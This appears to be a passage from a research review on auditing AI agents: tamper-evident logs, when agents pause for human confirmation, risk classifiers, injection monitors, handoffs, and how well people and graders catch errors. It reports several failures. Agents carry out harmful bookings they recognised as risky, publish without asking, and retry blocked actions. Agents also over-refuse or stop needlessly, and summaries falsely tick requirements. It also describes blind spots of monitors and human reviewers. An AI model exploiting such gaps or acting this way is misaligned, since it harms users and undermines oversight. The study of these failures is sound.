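*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder for disputes in which neither side trusts the other's log. Each event has eight fields: the action the model proposed, the checks applied to it, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources the agent had consulted, the software versions, and who had delegated the task. Recording the proposed action separately from the command that ran lets an auditor distinguish a bad decision from a harness error. The recorder leaves out reasoning text, which the approval rule doesn't need, because it varies between models, raises privacy concerns, and may be something that model providers forbid customers to log.

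The recorder links the events in a hash chain and also groups them into batches, usually of 100. For each batch, it hashes the events' digests in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one digest remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets an auditor confirm that an event belongs to the batch using only about seven other digests. The recorder combines each batch's final digest with the one from the previous batch and publishes the result on a public blockchain, where neither side can change it. The operator can also encrypt each event with a separate key, so the researcher could prove that she refused the booking without revealing the rest of her browsing.

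To test the design, Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed every reordering and nine out of ten edits and deletions. It missed changes to the final entry, because no later entry contained its digest. That could matter for the museum run, where a booking might be the agent's last action. The batch digests caught these changes. Only publication exposed a fork, in which the operator keeps two internally consistent histories and shows different ones to different people.

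The recorder took a median of 48 microseconds per event, compared with 20 for a plain log. The team projects publication fees of $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost blockchain network. Delay and expense are therefore weak reasons for not protecting a log's integrity, although nearly all the test events were synthetic, with only 38 real events from five runs of a coding agent.

Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. If an action bypasses the recorder, or the operator suppresses an event before the batch closes, the omission can't be detected from the log. The operator can also delay publication to gain time to rewrite the log.

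### The evidence in "Auditable Agents"

Nian and colleagues support their position with results from three of their own tools. To show that current systems fall short, they scanned six open-source agent projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scanner analyzed the code without running it and produced 617 security findings, with 269 classed as critical and 134 in its highest confidence tier. Nearly two thirds concerned functions that accept unchecked input from the model.

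In *Agent Audit*, Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026) tested the scanner on their own benchmark of 42 known flaws. It found 40 and raised 6 false alarms. But when they ran a newer version on OpenClaw, automatic triage marked 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions broad privileges. That rate may not apply to the six projects, but it seems safer to treat the 617 findings as warnings than as confirmed flaws.

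A larger problem is that the scanner looks for security flaws, not missing log fields. Nian and colleagues argue that a system without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, and they call the result indirect evidence. The inference is plausible, but security doesn't guarantee that a system logs approvals, and a system with poor input checks can still log every one. A more direct test would be to take a rule such as the researcher's and count how many of the six projects keep a log that could show whether the agent followed it.

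The group's second result is that checking and recording each tool call adds little delay. In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) built software that intercepts each call before it runs, scans its arguments for 22 suspicious patterns and checks them against written rules. The software then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model usually takes at least a second to reply, so the user would not notice the delay.

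The calls ran on a local installation, which keeps network delay low. The stated timing covers extracting text, the round trip to the checking service and the checks themselves. Yuan and colleagues don't list signing or storage, so the figure may not include all the time that recording takes. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* similarly describes hash-chained logs and rule checks that take less than a millisecond, though this timing too is a developer's measurement of its own product.

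The software also blocked all 48 attacks in the team's own test set, and it wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls, all of them legitimate database queries. These results are weaker evidence about browsing agents, because the patterns cover things like database commands and file paths, whereas a browsing agent often returns only a pair of coordinates to click. To apply the researcher's rule, the harness would have to identify what is at those coordinates and whether clicking there submits a form.

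*When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether anyone can assign responsibility once the logs are gone. In its experiments, groups of four to six agents write a text together, and each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words. An auditor who holds all the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which part. These estimates were correct for 82% to 87% of tokens, while two language models that guessed from the text alone stayed below 33%.

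Finding the agent that caused a failure was much harder. When names were removed from the transcripts, the method identified the right agent in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, compared with 0% to 4.2% without the hidden signal. Even with names intact, the same procedures succeeded in only about 33% to 54% of cases. The method also needs every agent to cooperate in advance, and it was not designed to withstand someone deliberately removing or forging the signal.

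It would hardly help the researcher. She used one agent, so authorship isn't in doubt, and forty prices are probably too little text to carry a signal. The surviving text also can't show whether she approved a form. Nian and colleagues accept this last limit and treat recovery as a fallback rather than a substitute for logging.

### Are the five conditions necessary and sufficient?

Nian and colleagues argue that the conditions are all necessary, because any one can fail while the others hold, leaving the verdict incomplete or untrustworthy. This follows almost automatically from their definition of a verdict, but it is less clear that every audit needs a verdict with all five parts.

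If the researcher is only looking for wrong prices in her own run, she has little reason to suspect that anyone edited the log, so it doesn't need integrity protection. The same unprotected log would be weak evidence in a dispute with the company that built the harness. Attribution also matters more when the agent hands the login wall to a second agent run by another company than when one person gives one agent a task.

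Lifecycle coverage has the weakest claim to be a separate condition. In the paper's example, a check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. Without a record of the blocked attempt, an auditor can't tell whether the agent was trying to get around the check. But if a rule forbids such retries, policy checkability already requires a record of the blocked attempt, because the rule depends on it. If no rule forbids them, the auditor can still judge whether the final email had approval. A deployer could also set the threshold for this condition to zero. The conditions therefore seem "jointly necessary" for a contested case with several parties, but not for audits in general.

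A more serious problem is that the five conditions may not be enough. Suppose the researcher's approval request times out and a bug makes the harness record "approved". The log contains the action, its context, every field the rule needs, the full chain of responsibility and a valid signature. It scores well on all five conditions, so the auditor wrongly clears the harness. Nian and colleagues could reply that a false field doesn't recover anything, but none of their metrics tests whether a recorded value is true. They argue that any sixth condition would either reduce to one of the five or be a design constraint, like privacy, but they admit they have no formal proof.

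The recorder's independence looks like a good candidate for a sixth. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares a tamper-evident agent log to a logbook kept by an aircraft's own crew. A flight recorder is more trustworthy because the manufacturer seals it and an outside investigator reads it. The paper proposes using secure hardware to verify the platform that writes the log. This would make it harder to swap in a harness that falsifies the log, but an approved harness could still contain the bug.

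A second record from outside the harness would be a better check on that kind of error. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes another sealed recorder, aims to establish what crossed the network rather than what an agent's framework happened to log. Network traffic could confirm that the booking form was sent. If the approval request had gone to the researcher's phone, the phone's message history could show that she never answered it.

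## When should an agent stop and ask a person?

Five kinds of trigger can make an agent pause and ask a person: a fixed list of actions, a classifier that rates the risk of each action, a monitor that checks for prompt injection, the model's own judgement that something is wrong or unclear, and an obstacle such as a login wall. Each misses different cases, so developers often combine several.

### Fixed lists of actions

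A developer can list the actions that need approval. For example, *Morae* (2025), a paper on agents that pause for their users' choices, includes a safety prompt under which the model should ask before the final step of any task with "external side effects", such as a purchase, deletion, appointment or message, but not before an intermediate step such as adding an item to a cart. The user must personally complete any CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep bots out). In the museum task, the agent could put a ticket in the basket to see the price but would have to ask before booking.

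Such a list is easy to explain, and with the right log it is easy to check afterwards whether the agent followed it. But a model may not follow a list in its prompt, and no list covers what its author did not foresee. For example, the £2 donation in the hidden field would go into the basket without the agent asking anyone.

Microsoft trained the rule into the model instead. *Fara-7B* (2025) describes a small browsing model that learned to stop and hand back control at "critical points" such as logging in or paying. Its developers tested it on 23 tasks on copies of popular websites, and it stopped in time in 19. In two of the other four, it marked an email as read, which is harmless. In the third, it liked a post that the user had asked it to like, and in the fourth, it published a post without asking. The true rate of serious failures could be below 1% or around 20%, because 23 tasks are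 too few for a precise estimate.

An agent that always stops before a critical point never finishes a booking. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the successor to such an agent to ask for permission and then complete the step. The training tasks cover eight cases, which differ in whether the user has permitted the irreversible action, fully specified the task, and supplied the necessary personal data. A request to book a standard room for certain dates doesn't count as permission to submit the form. The agent should fill it in, ask for any missing details, and ask again before submitting it. If the user has already given permission to submit, the agent needs to ask only for the missing details.

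Separating these cases is useful because the agent needs a different answer in each. The researcher told the agent to record prices, but didn't give it permission to book or an email address to use. It would need both to make a booking, and an answer about one wouldn't settle the other.

### Risk classifiers

A classifier can rate the risk of actions that nobody put on a list. The *WebGuard* classifier receives the current page, the proposed action and a description of three risk levels (safe, low and high), and returns one of the levels. The user chooses the level at which the agent pauses. When it pauses, the user can approve the action, revise it by hand, or reject it so that the agent looks for a safer one.

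*WebGuard* tested how well models could predict the risk labels that trained annotators gave to 4,939 actions on 193 real websites. GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet caught fewer than 60% of the high-risk actions in every test. A much smaller model trained on the paper's data caught 76% overall, but only about 67% on kinds of website absent from that data. The general models are now old, and current ones may do much better. Still, the paper's target of near-perfect detection seems right, because even at 95%, one risky action in twenty would go through without a pause.

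The trained classifiers also raised false alarms. They rated harmless intermediate steps of a passport application as high-risk, although the risk arises only when the agent submits the form. They also rated a "Checkout" button as high-risk, although it might only open the next page. That error would cause an unnecessary interruption on the museum's site, which shows the price only at checkout.

Unlike the classifier in *WebGuard*, the guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026) receives the user's task, and it has to label each proposed action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. A guardrail given the task could stop the agent from signing the researcher up for a museum's newsletter, a low-risk action that has nothing to do with prices.

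### The model's own judgement

Some harms can't be recognised from a list or a single page. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 office tasks built around such cases. In one, an agent has to book a spa session for a client. One page says that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, and another says that the session is in a hot tub at 40 °C. A careful assistant would check before confirming. Each task also has a harmless version, in this case with the tub at 32 °C. The server logs whether the agent confirmed the booking, so the results don't depend on another model's grading.

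Ten configurations of DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi models carried out the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. They had almost always opened the page containing the decisive fact. When Zhou and colleagues showed DeepSeek models the same pages and asked whether to proceed, the models with extended reasoning switched on answered "stop" in 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks, but they often went ahead during the runs. In more than 80% of one DeepSeek model's harmful runs, the conflict appeared in its reasoning text before it confirmed the booking.

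A monitor that reads the reasoning text could perhaps pause some of these runs, but it would not help with models that write little before they act. Another DeepSeek model, with extended reasoning switched off, left the decisive fact out of its text in almost 99% of its harmful runs.

Naming the specific hazard in the user's instruction worked far better than prompting the model to check itself. Zhou and colleagues paused runs at the final review page and asked the model whether the action should go ahead as it stood. This reduced harmful confirmations by only 5 percentage points without extended reasoning and 12 with it. A general instruction to look for anything unsafe reduced them by about 22 points. Naming the hazard brought the rate of harmful confirmations down to between 1.1% and 22.0%. If the researcher already knows that some museums add donations at checkout, she should say so in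 the prompt rather than rely on the agent to notice and ask.

### Obstacles and failed checks

An agent pauses at an obstacle when it can't continue without help. Cloudflare's *Browser Run adds structured handoff for Human in the Loop* notes that a login wall can make a run fail. But a capable agent may get past the wall without asking. Obstacles are also a poor guide to risk, since an agent using a browser with a saved card may be able to buy something without encountering one.

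A developer can create more useful stopping points by checking the page before and after every action. Michelson, Bibal and Minton (2026), in *Agents on a LEASH*, divide a task into very small steps and check each one this way. To log in, the agent must first find the username field. It then types the username and checks that it appears in the field. After it clicks "Login", it checks that the button has disappeared. If the agent is on the wrong page or typed into the wrong box, a check fails and the software can record the error and stop.

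They used this method to screen submissions to the *Journal of AI Research* on its live site. The agent writes its verdict and reasons in a spreadsheet, and a person confirms the verdict before rejecting a paper or sending it for review. The agent therefore doesn't need to click the "Reject" button. Human reviewers examined 91 of its decisions from October and November 2025. The agent was nearly always right when it reported that a paper had passed every test or lacked a PDF.

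Its other verdicts were less reliable. The prompt told the agent not to judge the quality of the authors' answers to three required questions, but it sometimes marked an answer as missing because it was too thin. The check after that step confirmed only that a dialog box had opened and closed, so it could not catch the mistake. In the museum task, similar checks could confirm that the agent had opened the right page and filled the right cell, but not that it had chosen the adult price rather than the family price.

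Michelson and colleagues also gave Comet a single broad prompt for the same job, on a private copy of the site with five sample papers. Comet judged all five correctly in one run, scored 60% in another, and never finished the third. Their own agent judged all five correctly in all three runs. The test is very small and they designed the task, but it illustrates how much results can vary between runs with a broad prompt.

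### OpenAI's scheme

OpenAI combines confirmations, a prompt-injection monitor, a supervised mode and refusals in its browsing agents. OpenAI (2025) described these measures in a May system card (a developer's safety report on a model) for Operator, an early browsing agent. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) applied them to Operator's successor that July, and OpenAI's current help page, *ChatGPT agent*, still lists all four.

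OpenAI trained the model itself to request confirmation before it finalises an action that affects the outside world, such as making a purchase or sending an email.

Operator's injection monitor examines the current screenshot and pauses the run if it finds anything suspicious. The May card calls it the primary defence against injection, because injections succeeded against the model alone in 20% of OpenAI's test cases. The July model ignored 95% of irrelevant instructions in its visual browser, but it resisted only 67% of attacks meant to make it fetch and send out private data. A monitor that sees only screenshots can't detect hidden text, but an agent that also reads pages as text, as the July agent could, may still read it. The July card mentions several monitors and filters but doesn't explain what each one examines.

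"Watch Mode" required the user to supervise the July agent once its visual browser entered a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account. The mode stayed on for the rest of the run and paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation. This can establish that someone is present but not that she is paying attention. It also removes much of the benefit of delegation, since a researcher who has to watch forty visits to museum websites saves little effort over looking up the prices herself.

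Agents that refuse a task end it instead of asking a person about it. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse the riskiest requests, such as transfers between financial accounts. In the July tests, it refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, compared with 98% for the latest version of Operator. Agents can also refuse too often. Operator wrongly refused 13% of acceptable tasks in one test, according to the May card.

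These layers don't fully back each other up. The model decides when to ask for confirmation, so an injection that misleads the model may also stop it from asking. The monitor and Watch Mode don't depend on the model's judgement in the same way. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a third-party guide to Anthropic's coding agent, similarly advises against automating financial transfers or legal acceptance in a browser without an "independent human confirmation path". A harness could provide one by blocking payments until the user approves them in a separate window.

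According to the handbook, Claude Code can also control a user's desktop, but the feature is off by default and the user has to approve each application. Pressing Escape aborts the current action, and the software intercepts the key press so that nothing on the screen can use it to dismiss a dialog. Approval applies to a whole application, however, so a user who approves a browser hasn't decided whether the agent may book a ticket in it.

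### Recall and needless interruptions

The July card reports a confirmation recall of 91.0%, meaning that the agent asked first before 91% of the actions that called for confirmation. OpenAI calls the figure an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were errors in the test. Recall was higher on three critical types of action: 100% for financial transactions, 100% for changes to permissions, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

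Small differences between such figures mean little. The May card gives 94% for Operator and the July card gives 92.1% for the same version, and neither explains the change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and the card for GPT-5.6 both still have a section on confirmations. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT 5.5*, his commentary on the GPT-5.5 card, that the model scored 94% in general and almost 100% on financial transactions and high-stakes messages. He worries that the result may not extend to risks that nobody thought to test.

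A recall of 91% is less reassurance than it seems when a task contains several relevant actions. If the agent has to submit five forms and its errors are independent, the chance that it asks about all five is

$$0.91^5 \approx 0.62$$

If an agent asks for confirmation 91% of the time when it should, and its errors are independent, it would submit at least one form without asking in about 38% of tasks with five such forms. At 94%, the chance that it asks all five times is still only 73%. Real errors probably aren't independent, because an agent that misreads one ticket shop may misread every site that uses the same software. More runs would then have no missed confirmations, but those that went wrong would tend to miss several. At 91%, the average would stay at 0.45 missed confirmations per five forms.

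Recall also doesn't measure needless interruptions. An agent that asked before every click would have perfect recall but be useless. If the museum run takes 600 actions, 5 of which need approval, and the agent also pauses on 2% of the other 595, the researcher gets about 12 needless requests as well as the 5 necessary ones. The July card's table doesn't include the rate of needless requests, so a reader can't tell how much interruption OpenAI accepted to reach 91%.

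The harmless twins in *SEAM* give some idea of the trade-off in newer models.

| Model and setting | Carried out the harm | Completed the harmless twin | Stopped on the harmless twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 0.0% | 78.4% | 20.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, no extended reasoning | 0.7% | 65.5% | 32.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low effort | 3.6% | 83.6% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, high effort | 51.9% | 98.0% | At most 2.0% |

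Claude Opus 5.5 avoided every harm but stopped on about a fifth of the harmless tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol stopped much less often but carried out a few harms. A low harm rate doesn't always come from good judgement. At high effort, GPT-6.1 Sol carried out the harm in only 0.2% of runs, mainly because it kept repeating itself until it ran out of steps.

Whether a stop on a harmless twin is needless depends on what the user has already permitted. The tasks tell the agent to take care of a colleague's request and report back when it is done. Zhou and colleagues treat this as enough permission to book a safe session. Under the rules in *Fara-1.5*, a plain request to book something doesn't include permission to submit the booking, so an agent that asked first would be correct. Anyone measuring needless interruptions first has to decide what counts as permission.

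### When is asking worth the cost?

A simple decision rule helps to balance errors against interruptions. Let $p$ be the probability that the proposed action is wrong, $L$ the loss if it goes ahead anyway, $q$ the chance that the reviewer catches the error when asked, and $c$ the cost of asking. Without a question, the expected loss is $pL$. With a question, it is $c + (1-q)pL$, because the reviewer misses some errors. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

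$$q \times p \times L > c$$

Suppose the agent is about to make a non-refundable booking for $300, and there is a 2% chance that the booking is a mistake. A question takes the researcher about a minute, which costs $0.50. If she catches every mistake ($q = 1$), asking prevents an expected loss of

$$1 \times 0.02 \times 300 = \$6.00$$

This is twelve times the cost, so the agent should ask. If she approves almost everything without looking and catches only one mistake in twenty ($q = 0.05$), asking prevents an expected loss of

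$$0.05 \times 0.02 \times 300 = \$0.30$$

Asking is no longer worthwhile. With these figures, the reviewer would have to catch more than about 8% of mistakes to justify the question, so how often reviewers catch errors matters as much as the model's error rate.

When asking isn't worthwhile, it may still be better to skip the action than to go ahead. If the researcher only wanted one museum's price, the booking is probably worth less to her than its expected loss of $6.00, so the harness should block it and leave the cell blank. She could also reduce $L$ by removing her saved card, or raise $q$ by having the agent show her the full form instead of a one-line summary.

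The rule is too simple because it treats each question separately. Every needless request takes time and probably makes the reviewer less careful with the next one, so frequent questions can lower $q$ for the few that matter. The rule also leaves out correct actions that the reviewer rejects by mistake.

The hardest number to obtain is $p$, the chance that a particular click is wrong. Nobody knows it, and results from *SEAM* suggest that a model's behaviour during a run is a poor guide to it. Most systems therefore sort actions by their likely consequences. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends three tiers based on impact and reversibility. The agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions by itself, notifies an operator of medium-risk ones as it proceeds, and waits for approval before high-risk or irreversible ones. AWS advises developers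 to enforce the tiers at a gateway outside the agent so that the model can't skip them.

A confirmation can also authorize an action, which the rule doesn't account for. A booking in the researcher's name needs her authority even if she would overlook most mistakes in it, and her answer records that she gave it. She might therefore reasonably require approval for every purchase, regardless of the arithmetic.

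### One handoff from pause to resumption

Suppose the agent reaches the museum that shows prices only to people with an account. The researcher has an account, but she doesn't want to give the agent her password. Cloudflare's *Human in the Loop* documents a way for her to take over the browser briefly. The table applies this method to her run. The times are invented, and some log entries and a final check are additions to Cloudflare's method.

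| Time | What happens | What the log should contain |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The harness detects the login page and pauses the agent | The trigger and a copy of the page |
| 10:01 | It creates a link to the live browser and sends it to the researcher with the instruction "Log in, but do not buy anything" | The recipient, the instruction and both time limits |
| 10:04 | She opens the link and takes control | The time of the takeover |
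| 10:06 | She logs in and selects "Done" | Her identity, her answer and the time |
| 10:06 | The harness checks that the page shows her account and returns control to the agent | The new page and the result of the check |

The reviewer needs enough information to make the decision. For a login, the live page and a clear instruction may be enough. For an approval, AWS recommends a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the history of the run. The reasoning should probably not come first, because a plausible explanation might persuade the reviewer to approve a form without reading it. For the hidden donation, the reviewer would need the list of fields that the form will send.

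The person who answers must also have the authority to do so. A technician might be able to solve a CAPTCHA but have no right to spend the researcher's money. Cloudflare suggests sending the link through Slack or email, and anyone who obtains it before it expires might be able to act in the researcher's logged-in session. The completion event in Cloudflare's sample code includes success or a reason for failure, but not who selected "Done". A harness used for approvals should therefore verify the reviewer's identity separately.

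Cloudflare lets developers set a limit of up to 30 minutes on the agent's wait. Without a limit, the agent waits indefinitely. The link expires separately, after five minutes by default. One of Cloudflare's examples combines a five-minute link with a ten-minute wait, so a researcher who opened the message after seven minutes would find an expired link while the agent was still waiting. The harness could avoid this by giving both the same limit or by sending a new link.

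If the reviewer doesn't answer in time, AWS recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default. The second reviewer should have the same authority as the first. Under a safe default, the agent would leave the price blank at the login wall and go on to the next museum, and it would not make a booking without approval. If it went ahead after a timeout, it would be treating the researcher's silence as approval.

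A person can select "Done" without having finished the task. An earlier version of Cloudflare's guide used scripts that checked the page for signs that the person had finished, and the current version still offers this as a simpler method. It seems best for the harness to wait for "Done" and then check that the login succeeded, much as Michelson and colleagues check the page after each action. For an approval, the harness should also confirm that the form still matches the one the researcher saw, because a price or a date may have changed while she was deciding.

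Resumption can also fail. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT agent tries to continue from where it stopped, but it may have to restart the run or ask the user to take over again. It takes no screenshots while the user controls the browser, which protects the user's password but leaves a gap in the record. If the user accepted new terms or bought a ticket while in control, the screenshots would show only the pages before and after. The harness should at least record when human control began and ended, so that an auditor doesn't attribute the user's clicks to the agent.

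AWS advises logging every decision with the time and the reviewer's identity and reasons, but some products give organisations much less. According to OpenAI's help page, the compliance logs for business customers include conversations with ChatGPT agent but not its individual actions. If the researcher's university relied on those logs, it might find her approval in the conversation but could not check which form the agent then sent.

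## How well do people and automatic reviewers catch errors?

A pause before a risky click protects the researcher only if she notices what is wrong, and an audit after the run also depends on the reviewer noticing errors. Studies of browsing and coding agents suggest that people miss many errors. Automatic reviewers can do better on some tasks, but they sometimes miss errors for the same reasons people do.

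### People working with a browsing agent

The most direct evidence comes from three small studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at Microsoft Research. Each had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. The studies used Magentic-UI, a browsing agent whose interface shows its plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

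In the first study, each participant ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser, and try again. The researchers counted how many attempts the person and agent together got wrong, excluding those that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

| Task | Wrong attempts |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a certain restaurant in the cart | 1 of 9 |
| Save every tuna appetizer on a recipe site to a file | 5 of 10 |
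| Work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium | 10 of 12 |

A participant could notice a problem and still fail to fix it, so these figures don't measure how often people overlook errors. In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it instead. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three reached the correct answer.

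Some participants also hadn't decided what a correct answer would be. The aquarium's price changed from day to day, and of the three people who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one the weekend price. Only two people realised the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state. One had received a question about it from Magentic-UI, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

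In the one failure in the pizza task, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two. Checking the cart would have revealed the error, but the log's clear statement gave the participant no reason to check. A harness could prevent this kind of mistake by reading the cart after each click and displaying its contents beside the agent's description.

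### Why a reasonable process persuades reviewers

In the second study, participants judged whether the answers from finished runs were correct. The team made three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A short text linked its claims to screenshots. A "specification" listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met.

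| Summary | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each design came with its own three tasks, so the specification may have done best partly because its tasks were easier. Participants' explanations are more informative than the ranking. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One explained, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

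Good and bad runs often follow the same plan, so a reasonable-looking process is weak evidence that the answer is right. To find a museum's adult ticket price, an agent should open the official site, go to the visitors' page and copy the price. A flowchart would show those steps even if the agent copied the child price by mistake. Suppose 10% of runs end in a wrong answer, and the process looks reasonable in 95% of the correct runs and 90% of the wrong ones. After seeing a reasonable process, a reviewer should lower her estimate of the chance of an error only from 10% to about 9.5%, but people seem to lower it much further.

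Having evidence available also reassured people, even when they didn't open all of the screenshots. Omissions are also hard to spot in a record of the agent's actions. In most of the wrong attempts at the tuna task, the agent never scrolled down to the recipes in the appetizer section, although the section's heading was visible. A reviewer could check every recipe in the resulting file, find them all correct, and still not discover that others were missing.

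Hiding the process doesn't solve the problem either. Participants with the specification had trouble fitting its separate items together and went back to the full trace more often than with the other two designs. The checklist could also mislead them, because the team ticked requirements that the trace wrongly recorded as met, as an agent summarising its own work might do.

### A better interface and its effect

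For the third study, the team linked the specification directly to the trace and recruited twelve new participants. Each person judged four answers with the standard display and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per answer.

The team reports its results as Hedges' $g$, a measure of how large a difference is compared with the ordinary variation between measurements:

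$$g = J \times \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{standard}}}{s}$$

Here the two $\bar{x}$ terms are the averages for each interface, $s$ is the pooled standard deviation, and $J$ is a correction slightly below 1 for small samples. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 seconds with the standard one. The pooled standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so

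$$g \approx 0.97 \times \frac{230 - 271}{62} \approx -0.65$$

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Outcome | Standard | New | Hedges' $g$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when an error was caught | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Accuracy on all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when an error was missed (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

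The difference in accuracy is two answers, with 37 correct judgments out of 48 instead of 35. The reported averages also imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the new interface helped them accept two more correct answers but not catch more errors. It also made them more confident about the errors they missed, perhaps because they took the column of green ticks as proof that an answer was right.

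The study had twelve participants, so its estimates of these effects are imprecise. The interval for time runs from a very large saving to a slight slowdown, and the interval for confidence barely excludes zero. The analyses of time and confidence also treat judgments by the same person as independent, which probably makes these intervals too narrow. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that the study had low statistical power.

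Reviewers probably miss a large share of errors, since these participants missed 22 of 48 in nearly ideal conditions. They were experienced, knew their job was to look for errors, and could repeat the task themselves in the browser. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life.

### Approval fatigue

Someone who approves individual actions has much less time than these participants did. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. The best figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but they cover commands and file changes on a programmer's computer and can't be applied directly to clicks in a browser.

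Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Most of these prompts are probably for safe commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out whether people notice the unsafe ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in a special test environment and knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, but the vendor recorded the tester's answer.

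The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic check, a classifier that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The post also gives the number of commands that only one of the two stopped, so readers can calculate how many were stopped by both and how many by neither.

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
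|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

People caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the automatic check let through, or about 5%. Adding the testers' refusals to the check would have raised the total number of commands caught from 937 to 943. At least in this experiment, people who had to approve everything would have been a poor backup for the automatic check.

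One reason for caution is that Anthropic sells the product it was testing. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users, although knowing they were in a study might have made them more careful. The post also doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the experiment, and a check that blocked every command would score 100%. Still, a real user would have to be several times more attentive than these testers to match the classifier.

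Attention also seems to fall during a session. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of this drop could be because people who approve quickly get through more prompts. If the drop is mostly fatigue, it affects when an agent should ask, because at a 5% catch rate the question about the $300 booking was no longer worth asking.

People may also turn off permission prompts that appear frequently. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have bypassed permission checks or selected "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. A product that prompts users about every action may therefore get less supervision than one that prompts them occasionally.

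Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model found that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

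In the post's one result involving browsers, the company Trajectory Labs tried 720 prompt injections against three Claude models with the automatic check switched on, and none succeeded. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed, so we can learn very little from the test about how much protection the automatic check adds.

A browsing agent's confirmation request could be easier to judge than a shell command, because "Buy this ticket for $300?" is plain English and the agent should ask such questions far less often. It could also be harder to judge, if a hidden field contains a donation that the question doesn't mention. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on browser confirmations, and one would be valuable.

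### Language models as graders

A language model can read a finished trace in place of a person and judge whether the agent succeeded. Developers use these graders to score agents and select training data, and the researcher could use one to review her museum run.

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, had six experts label 1,302 traces from agents built on four models. They then tested twelve graders on precision, the share of runs a grader accepted that had actually succeeded. The best grader, based on GPT-4o, scored 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it accepted had failed. These models are now old. When a second annotator labelled a subset of the traces, the two annotators agreed on success 89.3% of the time.

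WebJudge, a widely used grader, extracts the key points of the task, scores each screenshot for relevance, and then judges the run from the most relevant screenshots and the full list of actions. It leaves out the agent's final answer, which may be false. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs. But in the paper's own tests, WebJudge accepted at least 22% of the runs that people considered failures, and the older WebVoyager grader accepted at least 45%.

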